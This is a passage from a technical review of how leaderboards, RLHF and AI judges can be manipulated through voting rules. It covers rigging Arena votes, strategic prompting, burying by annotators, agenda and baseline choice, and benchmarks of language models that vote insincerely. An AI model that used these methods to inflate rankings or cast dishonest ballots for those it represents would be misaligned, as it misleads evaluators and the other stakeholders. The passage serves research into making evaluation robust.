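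This reduced the largest gain from adding models to 8 places, down from 15, but the average of each model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A milder setting of the method limited the largest gain to 10 places and lowered the average to 2.63, while full harmonic weighting raised the average to 4.39.

The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody is manipulating it, reversing about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models in the preferred setting. The weights depend on which models enter, because a new model that ranks above a rival pushes that rival down and reduces the weight of its wins. Fleisig and colleagues have not yet tested how the method affects other manipulations.

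Some evidence from national politics suggests that harmonic scoring helps. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of the Pacific island states of Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru, which uses the harmonic version. People in both countries have voted and nominated candidates strategically, but these tactics seem to have been far less effective in Nauru.

### Insincere votes

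Arena has more than 190 models, so if it chose them evenly, each would appear in only about 1 per cent of battles. Someone who votes falsely only when a favourite model appears therefore has few chances to help it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that false votes in battles between other models also work. If A is just behind B, a false vote for C over B lowers B's score and may let A overtake it. If B has 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, about 90 extra losses would lower its score by three points.

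Min and colleagues simulated this with about 1.7 million archived votes on 129 models. After 20,000 new votes, voting falsely only in a target model's own battles raised it by about four places on average. Voting strategically in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the target appeared in none of the new battles, it rose five or six places. A few hundred votes were sometimes enough to improve a model's rank. However, the targets started around 92nd place on average, where gaining ten places is worth much less than near the top.

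Fleisig and colleagues found that models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles. But false votes could raise every model below second place by at least one place, and many rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes.

The main results of both studies assume that the voter knows which models wrote the two answers, but Arena hides this until after the vote. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the battles, the average gain from voting strategically in every battle fell to four to six places.

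Defences helped only partly. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model that had less than a 30 per cent chance of winning under the current scores. Strategic voting still raised the target models by at least six places in the ranking. The filter also discards sincere votes for weaker models, so it would exaggerate the leads of stronger ones. Tests for suspicious voting patterns caught some manipulators, but those who mixed in ordinary votes were much harder to detect. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and stopping them from viewing many pairs without voting.

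Min and colleagues warned Arena about the risk in September 2024, and neither group cast false votes on the live site. Both studies show that vote rigging could work, but neither documents a case of it.

### Chosen prompts

Strategic prompting means choosing prompts that suit a favoured model and then voting honestly. It works even if the voter does not know which models are competing. Fleisig and colleagues identified the language in which each target model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 votes in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added votes moved some models. Grouping prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics, instead of by language, also gave gains of up to 14 places.

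These figures may also overstate what new votes would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of existing battles and considered any language with at least 20 battles. If a model won most of its few battles in a language by luck, the copies would repeat that luck hundreds of times. In their analysis, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. Luck could explain this, though a model could also have a real advantage in a language that few visitors use.

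Arena would find it hard to prohibit this manipulation, because a visitor who writes in Hungarian may simply speak Hungarian. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that extra Hungarian votes would not increase the influence of Hungarian. But equal weighting would give each vote in a rarely used language far more influence than a vote in English. Someone could then change the overall ranking with insincere votes in a language that has few sincere ones.

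A leaderboard's size offers some protection against all of these methods. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of added votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the total. Adding 10,000 votes to their archive therefore has roughly the same effect as adding 500,000 to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the archive, so they would be much easier to manipulate.

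## Misreported preferences: annotators and AI agents as strategic voters

Annotators and AI agents may care which option wins, and under the Borda count they can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking the options dishonestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain this way. Such rules exist, but each lacks a property that most designers want.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

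In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If there are at least three alternatives, each of which can win, and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

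Dropping any of these premises makes a strategyproof rule possible. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. If the rule may use chance, it can draw one ballot at random and elect that voter's first choice, so nobody gains by putting anything but their real favourite first.

Limiting the preferences that voters can have also works. Suppose again that responses differ only in length, and that five people want 100, 150, 200, 400 and 500 words. The median is 200. The person who wants 500 cannot raise the median by asking for 5,000, because their number is already above it. If the rule took the average instead, the result would be 270 words, and the same person could raise it to 500 by asking for 1,650.

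The theorem establishes only that an opportunity to manipulate exists in some profile. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that it reveals little about how often voters have such an opportunity or how hard it is to spot. The Borda count has a reputation for creating these opportunities often and making them easy to spot. Borda himself said his method was "intended for only honest men".

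*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used simulated elections to estimate how often some group of voters would have a reason to vote insincerely under each of eight voting rules. The Borda count was among the four most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, also known as instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Donald Saari has claimed that the Borda count minimises the chance that a small group can manipulate the result. His claim need not conflict with Green-Armytage's finding, which covers groups of any size.

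### Burying and retaliation

*Burying* means ranking a strong rival lower than one sincerely would, to reduce its score. In the five-voter example, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Blue's supporters already rank it first, so they cannot give it more points, but they can lower red's score by ranking it below green.

| Ballots | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
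| All sincere | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| One blue supporter ranks red last | 6 | 6 | 3 | Red and blue tie |
| Two blue supporters rank red last | 5 | 6 | 4 | Blue |
| All three rank red last | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |
| All three rank red last, and red's supporters rank green first | 2 | 6 | 7 | Green |

Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should win might welcome the third row, where two false ballots give the majority its favourite. In the last row, red's supporters see that red has lost and switch to green, which they prefer to blue. This result is harder to defend, because green wins even though all five voters prefer red to green.

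This happens because three of blue's supporters bury red, when two are enough to elect blue. If only two do, red's supporters can achieve at most a tie between green and blue by switching. Blue's supporters therefore do best if exactly two of them lie, but they have to coordinate to arrange that.

Green's victory is not stable either. If blue's supporters go back to their sincere ballots while red's supporters still rank green first, blue beats red 6 to 5. Red's supporters can then elect red by returning to their own sincere ballots, which starts the sequence again.

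### Elections in Kiribati and Nauru

In 1991, Kiribati's parliament used a form of the Borda count to choose which four of eight proposed candidates would stand for president. Each member ranked four candidates, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes how two groups of members agreed to swap preferences so that each could nominate one candidate and together they could keep out Teburoro Tito, the popular opposition leader, and Tewareka Tentoa, who led another group. They gave their lower rankings to candidates with little chance of becoming president. Tito and Tentoa got strong first-place support from their own sides but very few points from anyone else, and neither reached the ballot.

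This is clear evidence that organised voters can make burying work, and that voters with a large enough stake will try it. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the voters were politicians in a small parliament who knew one another's allegiances and could make a deal.

Since 1971, Nauru has elected its parliament with the harmonic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) that Fleisig and colleagues adapted for leaderboards. A ballot is valid only if it ranks every candidate. Reilly compares Nauru's system with the ordinary Borda count for ten candidates, with a first place worth 1 point in each. A voter who moves a rival from second place to last lowers that rival's score by 0.8 points under the ordinary Borda count and 0.4 under Nauru's version.

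With Nauru's weights, if the five voters voted sincerely, blue would beat red by 3.67 points to 3.5. Blue's supporters would not need to bury red, and red's supporters could not stop blue, because they already rank it last. But a first place is worth twice as much as a second, so voters whose favourite has no chance have a stronger reason to put a better-placed candidate first, a tactic familiar from plurality elections.

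The weights may explain why strategic voting seems to have worked less well in Nauru than in Kiribati, but the two elections also differ in other ways. Nauru's voters are ordinary citizens in districts of a few hundred people, with no formal parties to organise them.

### What an annotator could gain

Annotators compare responses in pairs, so burying works slightly differently. A blue supporter answers truthfully whenever blue is one of the two options, and lies only when choosing between red and green. If each of the five voters compares all three pairs, they give 15 answers. When two of blue's supporters bury red, only two of these answers are false, but blue goes from trailing red by 0.31 in the fitted scores to leading it by 0.27. The next stage of training can enlarge this difference too. At $k = 10$, the language model would go from producing red about 21 times as often as blue to producing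 blue about 15 times as often as red.

To plan burying, an annotator has to know which response is the main rival to their favourite, roughly how others will answer, and that the developer will combine the answers in a way that resembles the Borda count. An annotator who sees two responses at a time and no totals has little of this information. If the developer collects only one pair for each prompt, there is no third response to use for burying. An annotator could still lie about one prompt to change how the reward model scores responses to other prompts, but the effect would be much harder to predict.

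The gain is also small in a large group, so few people would lie for it. If 1,000 annotators divide in the same proportions as the five voters, one person who buries red reduces its lead over blue by about 0.0017. At $k = 10$, this lowers the odds of red against blue by less than 2 per cent. A single false vote nearly always has some effect here, unlike in an ordinary election, where it usually has none.

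Blue overtakes red only if more than a fifth of all annotators, or a third of blue's supporters, bury red. Annotators who don't know about one another are unlikely to do this, because they would have to lie about the same comparison in the same direction. Random false answers do much less harm. If 10 per cent of all answers are wrong at random, red's average win rate falls from 70 to 66 per cent, blue's falls from 60 to 58, and green's rises from 20 to 26. The scores move closer together, but the order stays the same. An organised fifth of the annotators can bring red level with blue by each lying about one pair in three, which makes fewer than 7 per cent of all answers false.

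The main risk comes from groups that can coordinate. A vendor that supplies much of a developer's workforce could instruct its staff, a campaign could recruit users of a chatbot that asks them to choose between responses, or one person could run many fake accounts, as happens in recommender systems. A developer would find it hard to detect a lie from a single answer, because honest annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. In the five-voter example, by contrast, nobody honestly prefers green to red, so any answer that puts green above red would look suspicious. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that annotators might misreport to amplify views they favour, but they present this only as a possibility and document no case.

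### Exaggerated preferences

When a developer pools everyone's comparisons, the most an annotator can do for a response is choose it every time. Some newer methods learn a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine these functions. These methods can account for how strongly people feel, but this also lets people exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a method is not strategyproof if it maximises either the total value to all annotators or the value to whoever is worst off.

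Their example for the first method has two annotators and two features, say detail and politeness. The first annotator values only detail and the second only politeness. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, while response B has 0.75 of detail and no politeness. A is worth 0.5 to each annotator, or 1 in total, and B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so the method picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth 0 to them and 0.5 in total. The method then picks B, whose total is still 0.75, and the first annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. In a slightly different example, the same lie works against the second method because it makes the liar look like the one who would be worst off under A.

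One annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. The eleventh claims to care a great deal about a feature of B that nobody actually cares about, so B appears to be worth 11 to them. The method picks B, and the total real value falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

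Their proof depends on letting one person report a preference at least as strong as everyone else's combined. One person could not outvote the others if they all felt as strongly as the method allows anyone to report. A developer could also put every annotator on the same scale, though this would discard some of the information about preference strength that the method was meant to use.

### What strict strategyproofness costs

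Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable total value. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A deterministic strategyproof method must follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses. A randomized one must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds, by Gibbard's extension of the theorem.

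To see where $1/k$ comes from, suppose that each of ten annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else, and that all ten value another response at 0.99. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, while choosing one annotator's favourite gives about 1, whether the developer picks that annotator in advance or at random. Choosing between two fixed responses does not help, because with enough responses available, the shared second choice will usually not be one of the two.

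This worst case assumes that annotators may have any preferences at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the *pessimistic median*, which relies on narrower assumptions. It uses each annotator's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much weight that person gives to each feature of a response. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable set of medians that the margins of error allow.

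The method assumes that every annotator values responses by a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is demanding, since more detailed responses are usually longer, but it explains why the method works. If the features can vary independently, the best behaviour has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. The method then amounts to a separate two-option majority vote on each feature, and nobody gains by lying in such a vote.

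In practice, the developer has to infer the weights from a limited number of noisy choices, and estimation errors can again let annotators gain a little by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper limit on this gain that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The limit is useful only if each annotator's comparisons cover all the features well. Covering only the responses that the final model is likely to give would not be enough, because a lie might lead to a quite different model.

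Part of their limit on lost quality also grows in proportion to the number of annotators. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many overall.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with enough annotators and comparisons, the method approaches the best possible average result. They assume that the median weight in a large group is close to the average weight. That is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, the median customer loses 1 unit by reading about the grant, while the average gain is 3.2 units, and adding annotators would not close this gap.

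Other researchers have designed payments that make honest reporting worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### When honest answers are the best strategy

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools answers without recording who gave them, is strategyproof under certain conditions. This result seems to contradict the case against Borda-style training.

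An AI system can choose between two options at a time using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If it faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training, its expected effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it drew an annotator at random for each pair and copied that annotator's choice. Annotators therefore gain nothing by lying, because under the equivalent random draw, an answer matters only when it is drawn, and it then decides only between the two options in that pair. The result holds exactly only if honest annotators always pick the option they value more and value options by a weighted sum of known features.

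The five voters show how this fits with burying. If each pair of colours comes up equally often, the system picks red 7/15 of the time, blue 6/15 and green 2/15, which are their shares of the Borda points. A blue supporter who buries red moves 1/15 from red to green and leaves blue's share unchanged. They then get green more often in place of red, even though they prefer red.

Burying helps a voter when a narrow lead in the scores has a large effect on what the system does. A chatbot chooses from all the responses it could write, and its developer trains it to favour those with the highest scores. The points that red loses then matter because they put blue in front. The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore suggests that the incentive to lie comes largely from how hard the developer pushes towards high scores, which the developer controls. It does not show that ordinary chatbot training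 is safe from misreporting.

They also study a *random dictatorship*, which draws one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. It is strategyproof, and a developer can often reproduce its average effects with a single model whose answers vary at random. But it ignores how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one option and a minority very strongly prefers the opposite, it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare.

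Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in all four cases, because the extreme pattern did not occur. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, it left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF. These estimates assume that the recorded choices were honest, so they measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule and do not measure how often people lie.

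### Small networks that learn to manipulate

Unlike annotators, AI agents that vote on behalf of different people or firms each have a definite interest in the outcome and usually vote in groups small enough for one ballot to matter. Successful manipulation then depends on whether an agent can work out which false ballot to cast.

Holliday and colleagues trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network controlled one ballot while everyone else voted sincerely. It used its own voter's utility for each candidate and limited information about the other votes, such as how many ballots ranked each candidate first, to choose a ranking. The researchers measured how much better off the voter was, on average, than with a sincere ballot. They tested eight voting rules, six kinds of information and networks of 26 different sizes.

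The Borda count was highly manipulable even when a network knew only who would win each head-to-head majority vote, and not by how much. In the five-voter example, a blue supporter can tell from that information that red is the strongest rival and green the safest place to put the spare points. Networks that also knew the margins gained noticeably more from manipulating the Borda count, especially with six candidates, but knowing the margins made little difference for most other rules. Networks needed fewer adjustable parameters to learn to manipulate the Borda count than to manipulate Stable Voting, a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

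A manipulator with full information and unlimited computing power could exploit instant runoff fairly often, but it was hard for the networks to exploit with limited information. The two most resistant rules overall, which a later section covers among the remedies, always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. A hybrid rule that does the same, but otherwise uses the Borda count, was much easier to manipulate.

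These experiments do not show what happens when several voters manipulate at once, as they did when green won in the five-voter example. AI agents may be more likely than people to do this. If a firm runs several agents on the same model with the same instructions, they will probably choose the same false ballot without communicating. They would then act as an organised group, but if they all bury the same rival, they also risk electing an option that nobody wanted.

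### Language models as voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 small elections to measure whether language models vote strategically. Each election has five voters and three to five options, and the benchmark covers five voting rules, including the Borda count. The model receives a preference ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and it returns a ballot. A program tries every possible ballot to find any that would have improved the result, and in exactly half of the elections there is at least one.

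Suppose the model plays one of blue's three supporters and the other four voters vote sincerely. If the model also votes sincerely, red wins. If ties go to blue, only one of the six possible ballots, blue, green, red, elects blue. The benchmark would count this ballot as a successful manipulation, and also as an optimal one because no ballot gives a better result. The ballot green, blue, red would be a *near miss*, since it is insincere and gains nothing even though a better ballot exists. If ties go to red, no ballot can help, so any insincere ballot counts as a *false manipulation*.

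These distinctions are useful because a model that often submits insincere ballots may be bad at strategy rather than dishonest. The benchmark also varies the instructions. In one version, the model is asked to vote according to its true preferences, and in another, to get the best result it can. A third includes a reminder that honest voting is important, and a fourth casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

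Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines for comparison but no results for language models. When manipulation is possible, a ballot chosen at random succeeds 12.8 per cent of the time under the Borda count, compared with 26.9 per cent under plurality and 29.9 per cent under instant runoff. A smaller share of the possible ballots therefore works under the Borda count, but this does not show that the rule is harder to manipulate, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for every rule. The average gain from the best ballot was the same under all three rules, about 1.3 places in the voter's ranking.

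The difficulty of finding an effective strategic ballot is unlikely to protect small elections for long. With five options there are only 120 rankings, and an agent that can run code and knows the other ballots can try them all, as the benchmark's program does. The risk of manipulation depends more on whether agents can see or predict one another's votes, and on whether the people who deploy them want them to vote honestly.

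### Lark's claim to resist manipulation

Some designers of AI systems have nevertheless assumed that the Borda count resists manipulation. In *Lark*, a system described by Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), a language model proposes plans for problems such as where to build infrastructure, and simulated stakeholders rank them. Lark combines the rankings using a Borda count that weights each stakeholder by influence. It keeps the plans that score best after a penalty for length, and uses some of them to create new ones. Tanugula and colleagues state that the voting method is "robust to strategic manipulation".

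The five-voter example refutes this as a general claim, since with equal weights Lark's formula is the ordinary Borda count. One false ballot produced only a tie in that example, but with unequal weights it can change the winner. Suppose one stakeholder with a weight of 0.4 ranks red, green, blue, and two stakeholders with weights of 0.3 each rank blue, red, green. Red wins by 1.4 to 1.2. If one of blue's supporters falsely ranks red last, red's score falls to 1.1 and blue wins.

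Tanugula and colleagues cite only Duncan Black's book *The Theory of Committees and Elections* for the claim. Holliday and colleagues cite the same book for Borda's remark about honest men.

No experiment in the paper tests the claim either. Tanugula and colleagues compared the full system with a version that replaced the Borda count with simple averaging, on 30 artificial scenarios. The full system's plans averaged 29.4 points out of 50 from AI judges, against 27.0 for the other version's. This is some evidence that ranking helped produce better plans, but the stakeholders were simulated and the experiment gave them no reason to lie. The claim would matter if real stakeholders sent their own agents to vote. Lark also makes modified copies of its highest-scoring plans, so those agents might find many near-duplicates to rank between a favourite and its rival.

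## Agenda effects: who decides what is compared, and in what order

A committee chair who can't add options or change anyone's vote may still decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. This is the classic *agenda effect*, in which the result changes because of which options are compared, or in what order, while everyone's preferences stay the same.

### Voting in sequence

The majorities among the three voters from the first section form a cycle. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. The chair puts two colours to a vote, then puts the winner against the third.

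| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | Red | Red against green | Green |
| Blue against green | Blue | Blue against red | Red |
| Green against red | Green | Green against blue | Blue |

If voters don't look ahead, the colour that enters last always wins, so the chair can pick any winner by putting it last. Voters who look ahead can change the result. If the first vote is red against blue, they know that red would then lose to green, while blue would beat green. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between green and blue, and blue wins. But each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so a chair who knows that the voters look ahead can get any colour by choosing a different order.

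An agenda can even select an option that every voter ranks below another option on the list. Suppose the list also includes pink, which all three voters rank just below red. If the chair starts with red and brings in green, blue and pink in turn, green beats red, blue beats green and pink beats blue, so pink wins even though every voter prefers red to pink.

In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that a chair's power can be almost unlimited when options differ in more than one way. Suppose that responses vary in both length and formality, and that each voter likes a response less the further it is from their ideal combination. If only length varied, the median voter's ideal length would beat every other in a majority vote. When both features vary, there is usually no Condorcet winner, and the chair can then arrange a series of majority votes that leads from any option to any other, however far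 the final option is from what the voters want. This result assumes that the chair can propose any combination and that people vote sincerely at each step.

When there is a Condorcet winner and everyone votes sincerely, the order makes no difference. In the five-voter example, blue beats whatever it meets.

### Choosing which pairs to collect

A full Borda count adds up the results of every pair, so there is no order to exploit. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a fixed set of votes don't depend on the order of the votes either. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that Arena uses Bradley–Terry scores for this reason. Arena had found that Elo ratings, the chess system that updates scores after each game, depended heavily on the order of the battles.

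What remains is the choice of pairs. Suppose that a developer collects $w$ comparisons of red with green, and $w$ of blue with green, for every comparison of red with blue. At the minimum of the loss, each colour's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but each pair now counts in proportion to how often it appears. For red and blue, with a negligible penalty on extreme scores, this gives

$$\sigma(r_R - r_B) + w\,\sigma(r_R - r_G) = 0.4 + w,$$
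$$\sigma(r_B - r_R) + w\,\sigma(r_B - r_G) = 0.6 + 0.6w.$$

If red and blue have the same score, the left sides are equal. Then $0.4 + w = 0.6 + 0.6w$, so $w = 0.5$.

| $w$ | Share of comparisons between red and blue | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Blue leads by 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 67% | Blue leads by 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Red and blue tie |
| 1 | 33% | Red leads by 0.31 |
| 2 | 20% | Red leads by 0.76 |

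Voters keep the same preferences and report them honestly in every row. If the original language model writes red and blue equally often and the developer pushes hard towards high scores ($k = 10$), the final model produces blue about six times as often as red at $w = 0.25$, but red about 2,000 times as often as blue at $w = 2$.

Leaving out a pair altogether has an even stronger effect. If the developer never compares red with green, or never compares blue with green, blue leads by 0.41 however many other comparisons there are. If the developer never compares red with blue, red leads because it does better against green than blue does.

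In the three-voter cycle, a developer who chooses which pair to omit has the same power as the chair. Collecting all three pairs equally often produces a three-way tie. Without any comparisons between red and blue, the fitted scores put blue first, green second and red last, although two of the three voters prefer red to blue. Omitting blue and green makes green win, and omitting green and red makes red win. The chair's power also comes from omitting a pair, because the two-step vote compares only two of the three.

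RLHF is sensitive to the choice of data when no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all the win rates. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this sensitivity to cycles, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent, but the five voters' majorities contain no cycle.

A developer can correct for uneven sampling by giving every pair the same total weight in training, which restores the ordinary Borda count. This works only for pairs that someone has compared, and a language model can write so many responses to a prompt that nobody will compare most possible pairs.

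### How much a bad choice of pairs can cost

Gölz and colleagues measured the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to what a method achieves. They compared RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model whose responses would win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model. (This is a version of the maximal lottery, which a later section explains.)

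RLHF and Nash learning both have limited distortion if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one fixed distribution and sets no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. With users as reliable as in the earlier example ($\beta = 4$), RLHF's distortion is at most 4.3. Nash learning's is at most 2.1, which matches the unavoidable minimum from the second section. For large $\beta$, RLHF's upper limit grows with the square of $\beta$, while Nash learning's grows only in proportion to $\beta$.

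RLHF can do much worse when developers keep the model close to its starting point, as they usually do. The following numbers use the construction in Gölz and colleagues' proof, with $\beta = 4$.

| Response | Value to 90% of users | Value to 10% of users | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 9.3% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 11.4% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | – |

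A is worth more than twice as much as B on average and beats it in 66 per cent of direct comparisons. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A, because B does slightly better against C. This would be harmless if the language model could learn to write C. When the original model almost never writes C and the developer allows only limited changes, however, the choice is between A and B, and training favours B.

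More reliable users make this worse. At $\beta = 8$, a much smaller minority is enough to put B ahead, and A can then be worth about 100 times as much as B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The example requires a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model tends to write. A developer could create one by reusing comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also note that many copies of C would have the same effect as sampling C more often, so near-duplicates can change the agenda even when the developer draws pairs evenly.

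RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer can choose pairs freely. The proof uses a chain of responses that resembles McKelvey's chain of votes. Three groups of users are equally large, and the first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. Each new response takes all the value from the group that currently gets the most and gives slightly less than half of it to each of the other two. Two of the three groups therefore prefer the new response, although the average value has fallen. At $\beta = 4$, the second response is worth nothing to one group and 0.49 to each of the others. It beats the first in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, while the average falls from 0.333 to 0.328.

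If annotators compare almost only neighbouring responses in this chain, each response scores higher than the one before it. Training then favours the last response, which is worth almost nothing to anyone if the chain is long enough.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases. It uses each pair's win rate separately, so collecting more comparisons of a pair makes the estimate of its win rate more precise without giving that pair more influence. It still needs some comparisons of every pair.

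Nobody is likely to build such a chain on purpose, but Gölz and colleagues warn that Arena's uneven sampling could also distort its ranking. Arena's reweighting should prevent this if each pair has plenty of votes.

### One opponent for every model

Many benchmarks replace human voters with an AI judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. To save money, benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with a single *baseline* model and rank the models by their win rates against it, so whoever picks the baseline decides which comparisons are made.

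The five voters' ranking depends on which option is the baseline. With green as the baseline, red wins 100 per cent of its comparisons and blue wins 60 per cent, so red ranks first. With red as the baseline, blue beats it and ranks first. With blue as the baseline, red and green each win 40 per cent and tie for second place, although every voter prefers red to green.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20 per cent of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61 per cent of the models.

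The rankings changed because the sizes of the wins did not fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied with each other, for example, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 per cent of the time. The head-to-head results over the whole benchmark contained no cycles, so a rule that used only the winner of each pair would have produced one ranking, apart from any ties. On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, had inconsistent preferences between three models' answers in 4 to 8 per cent of cases, most often when the models were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent.

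As a remedy, Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran a full tournament, comparing every model with every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After an adjustment for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent on one measure and from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent on another. A full tournament of 20 models takes 190 pairings instead of 19. They also tested a version with fewer comparisons, in which a new model meets only about five opponents, chosen by its score so far. This version agreed with Arena almost as well as the full tournament.

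The full tournament is a Borda count, so it has the same problems described in the earlier sections. Adding a model can change the other models' win rates, which cannot happen with a fixed baseline, and near-duplicates can again affect the ranking.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, using 22 newer models, five AI judges and about 866,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard. They measured how closely the ranking produced with each baseline matched the ranking from the full tournament, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the scores ranged from 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, to 0.82 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest. When they compared the rankings with Arena's instead, the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

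Part of this effect comes from lost information. The strongest model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts give no information about how the others compare. They estimate that even with the most informative baseline, it would take about 1,000 prompts to detect reliably that one model is better than another by 55 to 45, so some of the movement between baselines is due to chance. They recommend a baseline from the middle of the field. Neither study found anyone choosing a baseline to favour a particular model, but a company that publishes its own comparisons could easily do so.

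### Knockouts between candidate answers

AI systems also use sequences of votes much like the chair's. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), a language model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a knockout tournament selects one. AI verifiers, typically five, decide each match by majority vote. Each verifier judges one aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy.

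Whoever arranges the bracket has less power than the chair in McKelvey's result. The arrangement can change the winner only if no solution would beat all the others, or if the verifiers' verdicts are partly random. Even a well-placed solution has to beat three opponents, so one that would lose to all the others can never win if the verdicts are consistent.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers. Some of that inconsistency comes from the order in which a judge reads two answers, which the next section covers. Guan and Du report that each verifier's preferences were consistent in 89 to 98 per cent of sets of three solutions. But the majority decides the matches, and majority preferences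 can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent.

Guan and Du tested five random brackets for each problem. Across brackets, accuracy on any set of problems varied by at most about four percentage points. On 93 competition mathematics problems, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy ranged from 53.8 to 58.1 per cent, a difference of four problems. Guan and Du attribute this stability partly to most problems having several correct solutions, so if a bad draw eliminated one, others remained in the bracket.

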